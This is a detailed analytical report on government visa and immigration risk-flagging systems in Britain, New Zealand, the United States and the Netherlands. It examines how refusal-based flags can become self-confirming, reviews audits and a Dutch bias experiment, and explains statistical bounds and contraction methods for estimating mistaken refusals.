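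JCWI stopped the tool but did not get a declaration that it was unlawful. The withdrawal shows that the Home Office preferred redesigning the tool to defending it in court, possibly for several reasons. Senior managers later told Neal's inspectors that the challenge had made them reconsider their approach, and that the pandemic, which had sharply reduced applications, was a good time to make the change. The settlement terms listed by Monckton Chambers concern future systems and do not include a review of past refusals. Applicants whom officers had refused because of a red rating therefore still had those refusals on their records.

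### What replaced the streaming tool

Under the interim system, staff checked four facts by hand:

- whether the applicant had visited Britain or Ireland, or lived in the Schengen area or the wider European Economic Area, in the past five years
- whether the trip would cost no more than 10% of her stated annual income
- whether she or her sponsor had been in work for the past two years
- whether she planned to stay for less than a month

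An application that met at least three of the criteria went to a junior officer as "non-complex", and the rest went to a more senior one. Nationality played no part, as the Home Office had promised in the statement reported by the BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*, and refusals did not count directly. The criteria could still put people from poorer countries at a disadvantage. A first-time traveller who earns £8,000 a year and spends £1,000 on the trip fails both the travel and cost criteria, so her application is complex however steady her job is.

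In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, and the following month it introduced CARS, the tool it still uses for visit visas. The list again draws on refusals, but on a narrower set. According to Neal, a nationality is listed because of the number of its nationals who have claimed asylum in Britain, or because of its refusal rates under two paragraphs on deception in the immigration rules. Officials compare each nationality's figures with the global average, and they told inspectors that they update the list twice a year.

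This is an improvement, because a finding of forgery is better evidence than an officer's doubt. But a different loop is possible, because officers find more forgeries where they make more checks. Suppose 5% of applicants from each of two countries submit forged documents, and checks always detect forgeries. If officers check 60% of applications from the listed country and 10% from the other, they will refuse 3% of applicants from the first country for forgery and 0.5% from the second. Applicants from the first country will then appear six times as likely to submit forgeries, although every refusal is correct. Dividing the number of forgeries found by the number of checks would give 5% for both countries, as long as officers chose which files to check regardless of how suspicious they looked.

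There is no direct evidence that this has kept any nationality on the British list, but the checks have clearly been useful. In one week, the Croydon team that handled them found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications CARS had sent it, notably more than staff had been finding before.

In the winter of 2022–23, inspectors found a practice that is more worrying for mistaken refusals. The risk profiles required extra checks on applicants of one nationality before any decision. A manager said this had created too much work, so officers now decided first. Applications they wanted to approve still went for the checks, but officers could refuse the others without any. They could therefore refuse someone without calling a bank or employer who might have confirmed what the applicant had said. The practice departed from the published policy, although the manager said a senior colleague had approved it.

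The profiles relied at least partly on outcomes. One sent all applicants who matched three broad criteria, including a particular nationality, to the complex queue because about 6% of those who had received visas later claimed asylum. Since about 94% had not, the inspectors thought the Home Office should have narrowed the profile. They also couldn't see how it would help, because it didn't direct officers to make any particular check.

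Neal's inspectors concluded that, on balance, the new system complied with equality law, and one senior manager called it "legally bulletproof", but the supporting work had weaknesses. More than a quarter of the profiles were past their review dates, and five of the equality assessments cited Wikipedia for statistics. At one centre, officers had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this.

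The evidence on whether the routing influenced decisions is mildly reassuring. Officers told inspectors that they ignored the routing, and in 81 of 100 sampled files the inspectors were satisfied that it had played no part. In the other 19, officers had written that they took the routing into account. Staff explained that this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it was there for audit purposes. Such a sample would not reveal officers who were influenced by the routing but did not record it.

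The queue affected waiting times. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officers decided about 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only about 50% of the complex ones.

The Home Office has since extended the approach. Its *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) made the once "interim" system standard for visit visas from April 2023, and its *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)* (2025) applied a version to marriage and family visas from April 2025. A further version covers family reunion. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution family reunion protection* says the department has assessed the system's effect on equality, and that the system does not discriminate directly unless a minister has authorised it. In December 2022 CARS had 41 profiles that sent visit applications to the complex queue. By 2025,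 according to Tuckett's inspection, it had more than 200 profiles.

### IPIC and other current British tools

Less is known about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which Chiusi describes as an "opaque" tool for prioritising and assessing immigration cases. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that it recommends cases for enforcement action, among other things. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officers who disagreed with the streaming tool faced a similar extra step. If the Home Office treats accepted recommendations as proof that IPIC works, it will again struggle to tell whether the recommendations were accurate or officials simply went along with them.

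Secrecy makes such questions hard to answer. The Home Office has often cited national security when limiting its replies to information requests, according to EIN's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, a summary of Chiusi's findings. Outsiders don't know whether Cerberus, a project for identifying threats at the border, uses fixed rules or machine learning. What Cerberus and IPIC use as evidence of risk matters more for mistaken refusals than that distinction does, since the streaming tool shows that simple rules can also create a self-confirming loop.

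### New Zealand's model of overstayers

Immigration New Zealand's withdrawn tool was meant to help the agency decide which of about 11,000 overstayers to deport first. RNZ's *Deportation modelling 'bringing back the dawn raids'* revealed in April 2018 that the agency had been piloting it for 18 months. The agency had analysed data including age, gender and ethnicity to find out which groups were more likely to commit crimes or run up hospital costs.

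RNZ's *Immigration NZ using data system to predict likely troublemakers* reported that staff measured the label, "harm", by past overstayers' convictions and unpaid hospital debts, and also looked at which groups made repeated failed immigration applications. These records differ in quality, since a conviction follows a court's finding about a person's conduct, while a failed application is an official's decision. An unpaid hospital debt partly reflects legal status, because overstayers are not entitled to free care. Deportation also limits the evidence, as a visa refusal does, because the agency can't learn whether someone it has removed would have caused any harm by staying.

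Critics called the profiling racist and feared that it would unfairly target Pacific Islanders. The privacy commissioner's office had not known about the pilot, according to RNZ's *Privacy Commissioner wants details of immigration data analysis* (2018). On 9 April the immigration minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, put the pilot on hold. The NZ Herald reported that he did so to let the country's privacy and human rights bodies check it. RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018) reported him as saying the agency had assured him that race and nationality were not among the criteria.

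The model was a spreadsheet that added up points. StatsChat (2018), a statistics blog, found that staff had set the points with very little adjustment for expert knowledge of what mattered most or for data on actual results. The minister presented the lack of a sophisticated algorithm as reassuring, which StatsChat found surprising. A simple table of points is easier to understand than a machine-learning model, but it can be just as wrong, and hardly anyone had tested this one against data.

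RNZ (2018) later obtained documents showing that the agency hoped to develop the spreadsheet into a model that would predict long-term harm. The documents also described a separate pilot that had singled out Indian students for enforcement. By July the agency had announced that it no longer used the harm model, according to Fayomi's (2018) official information request, *Total number of deportations processed using the high-harm pilot model*.

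### The American plan for automated visa vetting

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) abandoned its system before building it. In 2017 the agency asked companies for software to vet visa applicants and visitors continuously, partly by reading what they posted online. The software was to predict whether someone would contribute to society and the national interest, and whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts, criteria that followed the wording of a presidential order.

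No existing record measures a person's contribution to society, so developers would have had to choose a proxy label such as income. Terrorism is easier to define but extremely rare. If one visitor in a million were a terrorist, a program that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. In November 2017 a group of 54 computer scientists and other experts made both objections in a letter to the government, and civil liberties groups also protested.

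In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that ICE had dropped the machine-learning requirement and would instead pay a contractor to provide staff for the work. After talking to companies, officials had concluded that no existing software could do what they wanted. ICE made this decision before there was a working system, so there were no mistakes to count.

### Whether anyone had measured the errors

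| System | Label | Challenge | Stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| British streaming tool | Adverse events, including refusals | Judicial review over discrimination, the feedback loop and data protection | Redesign, including a review of unconscious bias and the use of nationality |
| New Zealand harm model | Convictions and hospital debts, among others | News reports and accusations of racial profiling | Checks by privacy and human rights bodies |
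| American vetting plan | None settled | Letters from experts and civil liberties groups | No suitable software |

None of the three governments said it had withdrawn its system because of a measured error rate. The challengers had no such measurements either, so they relied on what they could learn about each system's rules, data and purpose. That information is often enough to show that a system is unfair or badly designed, but it can't show how many people the system harmed.

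The Home Office could have partly tested its ratings. In the first two months of 2017, its Croydon officers approved about 3,120 visit visa applications rated red and 13,070 rated green. It could have used exit records, though incomplete, to check whether the red group broke visa conditions more often than the green group. If the red group had not, the ratings would have been a poor guide to risk, at least among people officers were willing to admit.

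Officials already used exit records in this way when the records supported their decisions. Bolt's inspectors questioned a visa for a man who wanted to visit his wife for three months at her expense, although she had little more than £400 in the bank. The Home Office replied that he had stayed for only 30 days. The inspectors were right that this did not justify a badly reasoned decision, but thousands of such records would have been a fair test of the ratings. The Home Office had no exit records for the roughly 3,300 red-rated applicants whom Croydon refused in the same two months.

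## Whether a risk flag changes the decision: the Dutch visa system

Risk flags can become self-confirming through refusals only if they cause refusals. If officers would refuse the same people without a flag, flagging does not change the refusal rates that the authority uses to calculate its next flags. A flag can cause refusals in two ways. It may lead the officer to expect a weak application and read the file accordingly, which is confirmation bias. Or it may leave the officer's judgement unchanged but trigger extra checks, which reveal grounds for refusal that nobody would have found in an ordinary file.

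Better training might reduce the first effect, but the second would continue even if every officer were impartial, as with the British forgery checks. Suppose 20% of the applications from each of two groups have a defect that justifies refusal, such as an employer who doesn't exist. Ordinary handling detects half of these defects and intensive handling detects 90%. Officers then refuse 10% of the group that gets ordinary handling and 18% of the group that gets intensive handling. If the authority flags groups with refusal rates above 16%, one of the thresholds in the Dutch system, it will keep flagging the second group but not the first.

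The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs has used a system to flag short-stay visa applications since the mid-2010s. *Ethnic Profiling*, an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC, dates the system to 2015, while the government's algorithm register gives 2017. Leaked documents, parliamentary questions and an outside audit have since made its rules public in unusual detail.

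### From the application to the track

*Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023), the ministry's own description of the system, explains how an application gets its flag. Once staff have entered the application in the visa database, software looks up the applicant, her sponsor and her employer in past applications and in lists from four partner agencies: the immigration service, the border police, the repatriation service and the labour inspectorate. These lists cover such things as overstays, asylum claims and forged papers. The software also checks whether the application fits a profile, a combination of characteristics that the ministry associates with low risk (an "opportunity profile") or high risk (a "risk profile").

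Each match gets a score, and information about the people involved always counts for more than a profile. The total score determines whether the software recommends the fast, regular or intensive track, and the intensive track is the Dutch risk flag. Most applications go to the fast track, a small share go to the intensive track, and those without any match go to the regular track.

The officer sees the track and a brief description of any match, but cannot access the underlying lists and profiles. She decides for herself how thoroughly to examine the file. If she refuses the visa, she must cite one of the grounds in the EU's Visa Code, and the track is not among them.

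In June 2023, the foreign minister described the profiles in answers to two members of the lower house of parliament, *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Podt (beiden D66)* (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Every month the software generates about 1,100 profiles, most of them opportunity profiles. It can use seven characteristics: the purpose of the trip, the place of application, nationality, sex, age group, marital status and occupation. Each profile combines at least three of these. Lighthouse Reports gives two examples of risk profiles: Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, and unmarried Nepalese men aged about 35 to 40 who applied for a tourist visa.

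### When a type of applicant becomes a risk profile

The thresholds for these profiles appear in SigmaRed's *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), an audit by a Canadian company that the ministry hired. The ministry considers only groups with at least 200 applications, and sorts them by the share of applications that officers refused and by the hit rate, which is how often the group matches the partner agencies' lists.

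| Type of profile | Refusal rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Below 5% | Below 0.25% |
| Opportunity | Below 2.5% | 0.25% to 0.5% |
| Risk | Any | Above 5% |
| Risk | Above 16% | 1% to 5% |

Both rates are percentages. SigmaRed calls the first a "refusal percentage", and the minister later gave hit rates in percent, such as 2.46% for Yemeni applicants. Three hits and 33 refusals in a group of 200 applications are therefore enough to create a risk profile.

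The ministry recalculates the risk profiles every month. SigmaRed's report notes that the data cover five years, with one month dropping out whenever a new one is added. A rise in refusals can therefore turn a group into a risk profile without anybody changing a rule. The same report states that the model "does not learn from past cases" and "does not evolve with new data", and the minister told the Tweede Kamer that it is not self-learning. These statements are true of the thresholds, which officials wrote, but not of the profiles. As with the British streaming tool, past refusals can affect future applicants without any machine learning.

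The five-year window makes risk profiles slow to appear and lapse. For example, a group might have a steady hit rate of 2% and the same number of applications every year, of which officers normally refuse 12%. If they refuse 40% in one year, the five-year average rises to 17.6% and the group becomes a risk profile. If the flag has no effect on decisions, officers go back to refusing 12%, and the profile lapses a little over four years later, when the year of high refusals drops out of the window. If the flag raises refusals to 20%, the average will still be 20% after that year drops out, and the flag's effect on refusals will keep the profile in place.

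The hit rate limits this danger, because officers' refusals affect whether a group becomes a risk profile only if its hit rate is between 1% and 5%. Below 1% a group never becomes one, and above 5% it always does. But the 1% threshold is not far above the average hit rate for all nationalities except Yemenis, which is 0.63%.

Some hits record what people did after the ministry admitted them, so refusals can also affect the hit rate. The minister's answers describe hits as a share of applications in one place and of granted visas in another. If the ministry counts hits per application, more refusals lower the rate. In a group where 2% of admitted visitors claim asylum, the hit rate would be 1.8% if officers refused 10% of applications, but 0.9% if they refused 55%, which is too low for a risk profile. The flag would then lapse because fewer people had travelled, and the ministry would have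 learned nothing about whether the group was safe.

SigmaRed itself warned that using refusal rates could create a "negative feedback loop" if the track influences officers.

### An experiment with 42 officers

According to Lighthouse Reports, as of March 2023 officers refused 33% of applications in the intensive track and 3.5% in what it calls the normal, "low risk" track, presumably the fast one. Like the British approval rates by colour, this difference doesn't show whether the flag caused any refusals. An applicant with an overstay on record is likely to be put in the intensive track because of her own history, and officers might well refuse her without any flag.

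The ministry tested the first route, confirmation bias, on its own staff in 2023, repeating an experiment from 2019. The government published the results in January 2024 as *BZ Bias experiment* (Rijksoverheid, 2024), and the full report, *Bias experiment* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2024), explains the design. Visa specialists wrote six fictitious applications based on real ones and printed each in three versions, labelled fast, regular or intensive. Each of 42 officers received all six applications, two with each label, and the label on a given application varied between officers. For each application, the officers marked whether they would approve or refuse it and how certain they were. All of them approved the same application, so the researchers excluded it, leaving 206 usable decisions.

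| Label | Decisions | Approved | Average certainty (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70 | 60% | 0.71 |
| Regular | 69 | 68% | 0.66 |
| Intensive | 67 | 61% | 0.66 |

Officers approved slightly more applications with the intensive label than with the fast one, the opposite of what confirmation bias would produce. The p-value for the differences in approval was .570, meaning that if labels had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large in 57% of such experiments. The ministry concluded that the label does not influence decisions and that the system "adds no confirmation bias".

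The data support a weaker conclusion. The difference in approval rates between the intensive and fast labels is about one percentage point, with a standard error of 8.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −15 to +17 points. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that officers simply follow the label, but it does not rule out that the flag lowers approvals by 10 or even 15 points. A five-point effect would be enough to raise a group's refusal rate from 12% to 17% and keep it above the threshold. The ministry would have needed about 1,500 decisions per label to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at these approval rates. Some applications were much easier to approve than others, and adjusting for this would narrow the interval slightly, to roughly −13 to +15 points.

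The ministry chose its sample size by assuming what it called an average effect of 0.5, although statisticians conventionally call 0.4 a large effect on the scale this test uses. With approval rates like these, an effect of 0.5 would mean a difference of about 60 percentage points between the fast and intensive labels, such as 90% approval with one and 30% with the other. The experiment was more sensitive than planned because each officer judged several applications, but it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 23 points or more.

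The study used real officers and systematically swapped the labels, so it gives better evidence on confirmation bias than comparing refusal rates across different applicants. The researchers also told officers that they could give their first impression and need not take long. A label probably influences quick judgements most, so finding no clear effect under these conditions is mildly reassuring.

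But each application in the experiment was a single printed sheet, and the officer could only tick a box. One sheet described an Indian woman with no occupation who had a "sufficient and regular salary". In practice an officer might ask her to explain that, and her answer might settle the matter either way. Officers in the experiment couldn't request a document, call an employer or hold an interview, so the experiment left out everything that the intensive track is supposed to change.

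### How extra scrutiny can raise or lower refusals

Two privacy consultants predicted this second effect before the experiment took place. In March 2021 the ministry's data protection officer had advised it to stop profiling visa applicants immediately, and the ministry asked for a second opinion. In *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen*, Terstegge and Hutter (2022) largely approved of the system, but they expected officers to refuse relatively more applications in risk profiles "as a result of the more intensive investigation", and to approve relatively more in opportunity profiles because those applications would not be investigated as intensively.

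Later in the same report they argue that the profiling does not cause the harm of a mistaken refusal, even indirectly, because the officer applies the ordinary visa conditions and doesn't know why the software selected the file. This is hard to reconcile with their prediction. If the profile leads to a deeper investigation, and the investigation leads to a refusal, the profile is one of the refusal's causes. The ministry also gives a different account of what officers know, saying that officers see a short description of each match.

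The ministry argues that scrutiny can help applicants. An officer who might otherwise refuse an incomplete application straight away can use the intensive track to hold an interview, obtain the missing information and perhaps grant the visa. Intensive handling could plausibly turn some refusals into approvals and some approvals into refusals. Suppose officers would refuse 20 of 100 flagged applications after ordinary handling. If intensive handling leads them to approve eight of those 20 but refuse ten of the other 80, refusals rise to 22. If they approve twelve of the 20 and still refuse ten of the other 80, refusals fall to 18. The ministry has not published how many decisions intensive handling changes in each direction.

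SigmaRed found that applications took a median of 13 days in the intensive track, seven in the regular track and six in the fast track. Some of the extra days may be waiting time, so they don't measure the depth of the investigation, but the delay burdens applicants whether or not they get the visa.

### SigmaRed's test for cause and effect

SigmaRed tried to find out whether the profiles influence officers, using past decisions on 2.47 million applications from January 2019 to January 2024. It weighted the applications to balance those in opportunity profiles and those in risk profiles on nationality, age, sex, marital status, occupation, purpose of travel and place of application. The weighted approval rate was 87 percentage points higher for opportunity profiles than for risk profiles.

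An effect this large isn't credible. If an opportunity profile raised an applicant's chance of approval by an average of 87 percentage points more than a risk profile did, putting every applicant in a risk profile would bring the approval rate to 13% or less. Officers approve about two thirds of applications in the intensive track. That track doesn't match the risk profiles exactly, because matches with the partner lists also affect which track an application gets, but this could hardly explain so wide a gap.

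The likely problem is a lack of overlap. The ministry builds its profiles from the same seven characteristics that SigmaRed used to calculate the weights, so two people who apply in the same month with identical characteristics fit the same profile. Hardly any applicants in opportunity profiles have close counterparts in risk profiles, and the few counterparts that exist get enormous weights. SigmaRed also reports a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and interprets it as evidence that its estimated chances of each profile are accurate. If the score does describe how well the characteristics predict the profile, such a high value indicates that the two groups contain almost no comparable applicants.

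Even with good weights, the test could not have measured the effect of a risk flag compared with no flag, which is the comparison that matters most for a self-confirming loop. SigmaRed removed applications without a profile, which make up nearly all of the regular track, so the test could only compare risk profiles with opportunity profiles.

In its summary, SigmaRed reports a "notable correlation" between profiles and decisions that remains after accounting for the recorded characteristics, and says that unobserved factors may explain it. But when interpreting its findings on bias, SigmaRed writes that the model "doesn't play a causal role" in the officer's decision. It had not shown this, and it recommended an experiment because it could not tell whether the model influenced decisions.

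In the proposed experiment, the ministry would place applications that officers would normally approve in a high-risk profile and see whether refusals rose. With real applications, this would measure the effects of both the flag and the scrutiny. In April 2024, the minister answered in *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2024) that such a study had already taken place, referring to the experiment with the 42 officers. The report on that experiment is dated three weeks before SigmaRed's. Because the experiment used printed sheets, it could test only the effect of the label.

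The ministry could also use the data it gave SigmaRed to examine whether the flag changes decisions. Among groups with hit rates between 1% and 5%, a group with a refusal rate of 15.9% gets no risk profile, while a nearly identical group with a rate of 16.1% does. If officers then refused a clearly higher share of applicants from groups just above the threshold than from groups just below it, the flag would be the most likely reason. This comparison would cover both routes, since the applications received real scrutiny, but it would provide little evidence about groups far from the threshold.

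### Why SigmaRed did not count false positives

A false positive would ordinarily be an applicant whom the system flags as a risk but who would have kept to the visa's conditions. SigmaRed called false positive rates "irrelevant". It argued that the model sorts applications by fixed criteria and makes no predictions, so there is "no concept of a wrong grouping". It added that calculating the rates would require comparing the model's predicted decisions with officers' actual ones.

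That comparison would have measured agreement with officers, so leaving it out mattered little. But a risk profile implies something about an applicant's risk, and the ministry could check this for the people it admitted. Officers approve about 67% of applications in the intensive track, and the partner agencies' lists show some of the visitors who later claimed asylum or overstayed. The ministry could compare these recorded outcomes for visitors from the intensive and regular tracks. It still could not identify the false positives among refused applicants.

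Many flagged applicants will turn out to be harmless even if the system works as intended. If a risk profile has a hit rate of 5%, 95% of the past applications in it produced no hit. A government may find this acceptable if the only consequence is a week's delay, but it is much harder to defend if the flag also leads to refusals. SigmaRed recommends monitoring for "misclassifications", which implies that a grouping can be wrong, and the minister accepted this recommendation.

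### Bias measured against past refusals

SigmaRed looked for bias by asking whether a group appears in risk profiles more often than its refusal rate would lead one to expect. Let *s* be the share of a group's applications in risk profiles and *r* the share that officers refuse. For groups A and B, the normalised ratio is

(*s*A / *s*B) / (*r*A / *r*B).

SigmaRed accepts normalised ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, a range it takes from 1972 Californian hiring guidelines. Suppose officers refuse 20% of applicants of one nationality and 5% of another, and risk profiles cover 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both ratios are 4, so the normalised ratio is 1 and the test shows no bias. The result would be the same even if both groups were equally likely to comply and officers were simply prejudiced against the first.

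Dividing by refusal rates reduced the average ratio between nationalities from 4.1, with very wide variation, to close to 1. SigmaRed describes this step as putting the groups on a comparable scale. But refusal rates are also one of the two inputs the ministry uses to make its profiles, so the test mainly checks whether the software magnifies differences in refusals. It can't detect a feedback loop, because every refusal that a flag causes also raises the number of risk profiles that the test treats as fair.

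The audit left out nationalities and other groups with 200 or fewer applications, as the ministry does when it makes profiles. SigmaRed notes that this removed a significant number of potentially biased nationalities and age groups. Many of those apparent biases may have been due to chance because there were so few cases, but the audit can't rule out bias against nationalities with few applicants.

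Only Yemenis, who submitted 0.121% of applications, fell outside the accepted range. Their normalised ratio was 0.52 in a comparison of 2022 with 2023. SigmaRed interprets this as too many risk profiles relative to refusals, but doesn't explain in its report why a value below 1 should mean that, even though the ratio in its worked example rises as risk profiles become more common. A separate comparison between nationalities also put Yemenis outside the range, by about 15%.

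The minister's explanation was that Yemenis had many hits as well as many refusals. According to the answers to the Tweede Kamer, 2.02% of Yemenis had claimed asylum after receiving a short-stay visa, against 0.17% for all other nationalities combined. This explanation is reasonable and exposes a weakness in the test. The test produced a warning about a group whose profiles seem to depend heavily on what visitors did after admission, but would have produced none about a group flagged strictly in proportion to its refusals.

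### The audit that the ministry rejected

Before turning to SigmaRed, the ministry commissioned the Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of IT specialists within the Dutch government, which examined 2.46 million applications from January 2018 to December 2022. The ministry refused to accept the Gilde's final report. The account below is the ministry's side of the dispute, based on four objections the minister gave in April 2024.

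The ministry had asked about bias in the algorithm, but the Gilde studied the relationship between profiles and officers' decisions, which the ministry says it already monitors. However, a feedback loop depends on this relationship, and SigmaRed later studied it too. The ministry monitors refusal rates by track, but this cannot separate the effect of the flag from the effect of weaknesses in the applications.

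According to the minister, the Gilde also wrongly assumed that the fast track marks honest applications that officers should approve, and the intensive track dishonest ones that they should refuse. The ministry is right that this isn't the tracks' official purpose, but its thresholds select groups partly by how often officers refused them. An application's track therefore gives information about the likely decision, and officers may know this.

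The third and strongest objection concerns decisions that depart from the recommended track. The Gilde apparently suggested that these could indicate confirmation bias, and the minister replied that they show officers are not following the advice blindly. This is true, but an officer can reject the advice in most cases and still let it sway her in close ones. Finally, the ministry objected to a comparison with Britain, because Dutch profiles never use nationality alone, whereas a listed nationality was enough for a red rating in the British tool.

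Both auditors recommended experiments on how the tracks affect decisions, so on the main gap in the evidence they agreed.

### The fall from 56% to 33%

The minister's main argument against a loop is that the algorithm does not lead to ever higher refusal rates in the intensive track. Between 2017 and 2024, the rate there fell from almost 56% to about 33%, while the rate in the fast track stayed fairly stable.

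This is good evidence against escalation, but a loop can also persist without escalating, as it does under the flag rule. Because the Dutch threshold is 16%, a flagged group's refusal rate could fall from 56% to 33% and the group would still be flagged. If officers would have refused only 12% of the group without the flag, then at both rates the refusals caused by the flag would be keeping the group above the threshold.

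The average refusal rate can also fall because the mix of applications changes. If officers refuse 56% of 1,000 applications in the intensive track, and the ministry then adds 1,700 applications from groups where they refuse 20%, the average drops to 33% even though the rate for the original 1,000 has not changed. Officers may also have become less strict, but that would not show what they would have done without the flag.

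Refusal rates for each group before, during and after its time under a risk profile would be more informative than the average for the whole track. The ministry deletes the profiles themselves within a month, but it could reconstruct much of this history from the data it gave SigmaRed, which recorded the kind of profile each application had matched. If a group's refusal rate fell soon after it lost its risk profile, without a similar fall in comparable groups, the flag had probably been causing some of the group's refusals.

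### Status of the system and the privacy inquiry

The system is still in use, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' entry in the algorithm register, last updated in March 2025. In the entry, the ministry calls the algorithm's impact "minimal" because a track is never a ground for refusal. The entry describes the human rights assessment planned for late 2023 as carried out in one place and as still to follow in another. In a June 2025 note, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) reported that a ministry-wide search had found no high-risk AI system and one "impactful" algorithm, already registered in 2023.

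The minister argued for keeping the system in an October 2023 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023). Without it, the minister expected longer waits, less objective decisions, and more illegal residence, asylum claims, exploitation and threats to public order. The letter does not estimate the size of any of these effects. The ministry relies on outside legal advice that using nationality in this way is not unlawful discrimination, including a 2023 note, *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP*, from the Landsadvocaat, the state's law firm.

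The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the ministry about the system's legal basis, necessity and proportionality, and sent further questions on 9 May 2023. A month later the minister confirmed that the authority had not examined the software itself. In September the minister promised, in *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), to tell parliament in due course what came of the request. The authority does not appear to have published an outcome.

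The system has also come up in court. In September 2026, Serdouni reported in *Nederland weigert visum aan Marokkaanse, daarna duikt geheim algoritme op* on a Moroccan woman who had applied three years earlier to visit her husband in the Netherlands. Her husband, who has Dutch and Moroccan nationality, was going to host her and pay for her stay. The ministry refused the visa, and the algorithm's analysis of her application emerged only during the long legal dispute that followed. In August 2026, the partisan opinion site Dagelijksestandaard.nl complained in *D66-rechters bemoeien zich er weer mee* that judges were demanding openness about the ministry's visa algorithms, though it is not clear whether this was the same case.

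## Estimating what refused applicants would have done

No one can observe how a refused applicant would have behaved, but an authority's existing records can rule out some possibilities. Economists and statisticians have developed several methods for estimating this behaviour, mostly using data from courts and lenders. Methods that rely on few assumptions give a wide range of possible answers, and those that give a single number depend on assumptions that are hard to defend for visas.

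### What three officers' records can prove

Suppose an officer receives 1,000 visit applications and approves 700, and 35 of those visitors overstay. If the officer had admitted everyone, the overstay rate would have been 3.5% if none of the 300 refused applicants overstayed and 33.5% if all of them did. In general, if *a* is the share of applicants admitted and *p* is the overstay rate among those admitted, the overstay rate with everyone admitted lies between *a* × *p* and *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*).

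These limits are called worst-case bounds, and the distance between them always equals the share of applicants refused. The Home Office refused about 20% of the visit applications it decided in the year to June 2025, so its bounds would be about 20 percentage points apart even with perfect exit records.

Other officers' decisions can narrow the uncertainty about what refused applicants would have done. Suppose two colleagues also receive 1,000 applications each, and the office assigns files at random, so the three groups of applicants differ only by chance.

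| Officer | Approved | Overstayed | Overstay rate among those approved | Possible rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 35 | 5% | 3.5% to 33.5% |
| Middle | 800 | 46 | 5.75% | 4.6% to 24.6% |
| Lenient | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 6% to 16% |

All three groups have the same underlying rate, and it has to fit all three ranges, so it lies between 6% and 16%.

The same records also give lower and upper bounds on the number of mistaken refusals. The lenient officer admitted 840 people who went home on time, while the strict officer admitted only 665. Since the two groups of applicants are alike, at least about 840 of the strict officer's applicants would also have gone home on time, so at least 175 of the 300 refusals were mistaken. If everyone the lenient officer refused would also have gone home on time, the number rises to 275. With only 1,000 files per officer, chance could move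 the lower bound of 175 by nearly 40 either way, but with 10,000 each it would be fairly precise.

This calculation puts a minimum on the number of mistaken refusals without any guess about how refused people would have behaved. It requires only accurate outcomes, officers of different leniency and files assigned to them at random. It doesn't identify which refusals were mistaken. It also doesn't settle whether the strict officer was too strict, because the 300 refused applicants included between 25 and 125 people who would have overstayed.

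### Making a lenient officer stricter

A visa authority may also want to know whether a model would choose better than its officers. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method for this called contraction and tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The analyst starts with the most lenient decision-maker and uses the model to make that person's decisions stricter.

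In the example, the lenient officer approved 900 applicants, of whom 60 overstayed. The model, trained on other files, scores these 900 people for risk, and the analyst removes the 100 with the highest scores. The officer admitted all 100, so their outcomes are on file, and 35 of them overstayed. That leaves 800 approvals and 25 overstays per 1,000 applications. The middle officer also approved 800 but had 46 overstays. Luck alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 90 comparisons, so the model probably picks out risky applicants better than the middle officer.

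Contraction can also show whether an authority could refuse fewer people without more overstays. Suppose the 30 riskiest of the 900 approved applicants include 14 who overstayed. Removing those 30 leaves 870 approvals and 46 overstays, the same number of overstays as the middle officer had, with 70 fewer refusals.

Contraction works because the analyst only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known. For the same reason, it can't test a policy more generous than the lenient officer's or estimate what the 100 people whom that officer refused would have done. The comparison tests the lenient officer and the model together, because the model on its own might have admitted some of those 100, with unknown results. If even the most lenient officer approves only 5% of some type of applicant, the analyst can use contraction to compare ways of admitting fewer than 5%, but not to find out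 whether admitting 50% would have been safe.

The best-known use of this idea is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which analysed bail decisions in New York City for about 758,000 cases of people arrested between 2008 and 2013. The city's judges differ in leniency and receive cases more or less by chance, depending on who is on duty. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, then compared its choices with those of stricter judges. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

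In a simulation covering all defendants, the model's choices would have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These figures are less secure than the comparison between judges, because the model would have released some people whom judges detained, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. The researchers also point out that judges may have aims other than preventing the outcome the model predicts. Visa officers may have other aims too, and may, for example, refuse someone over a false document however likely she is to go home.

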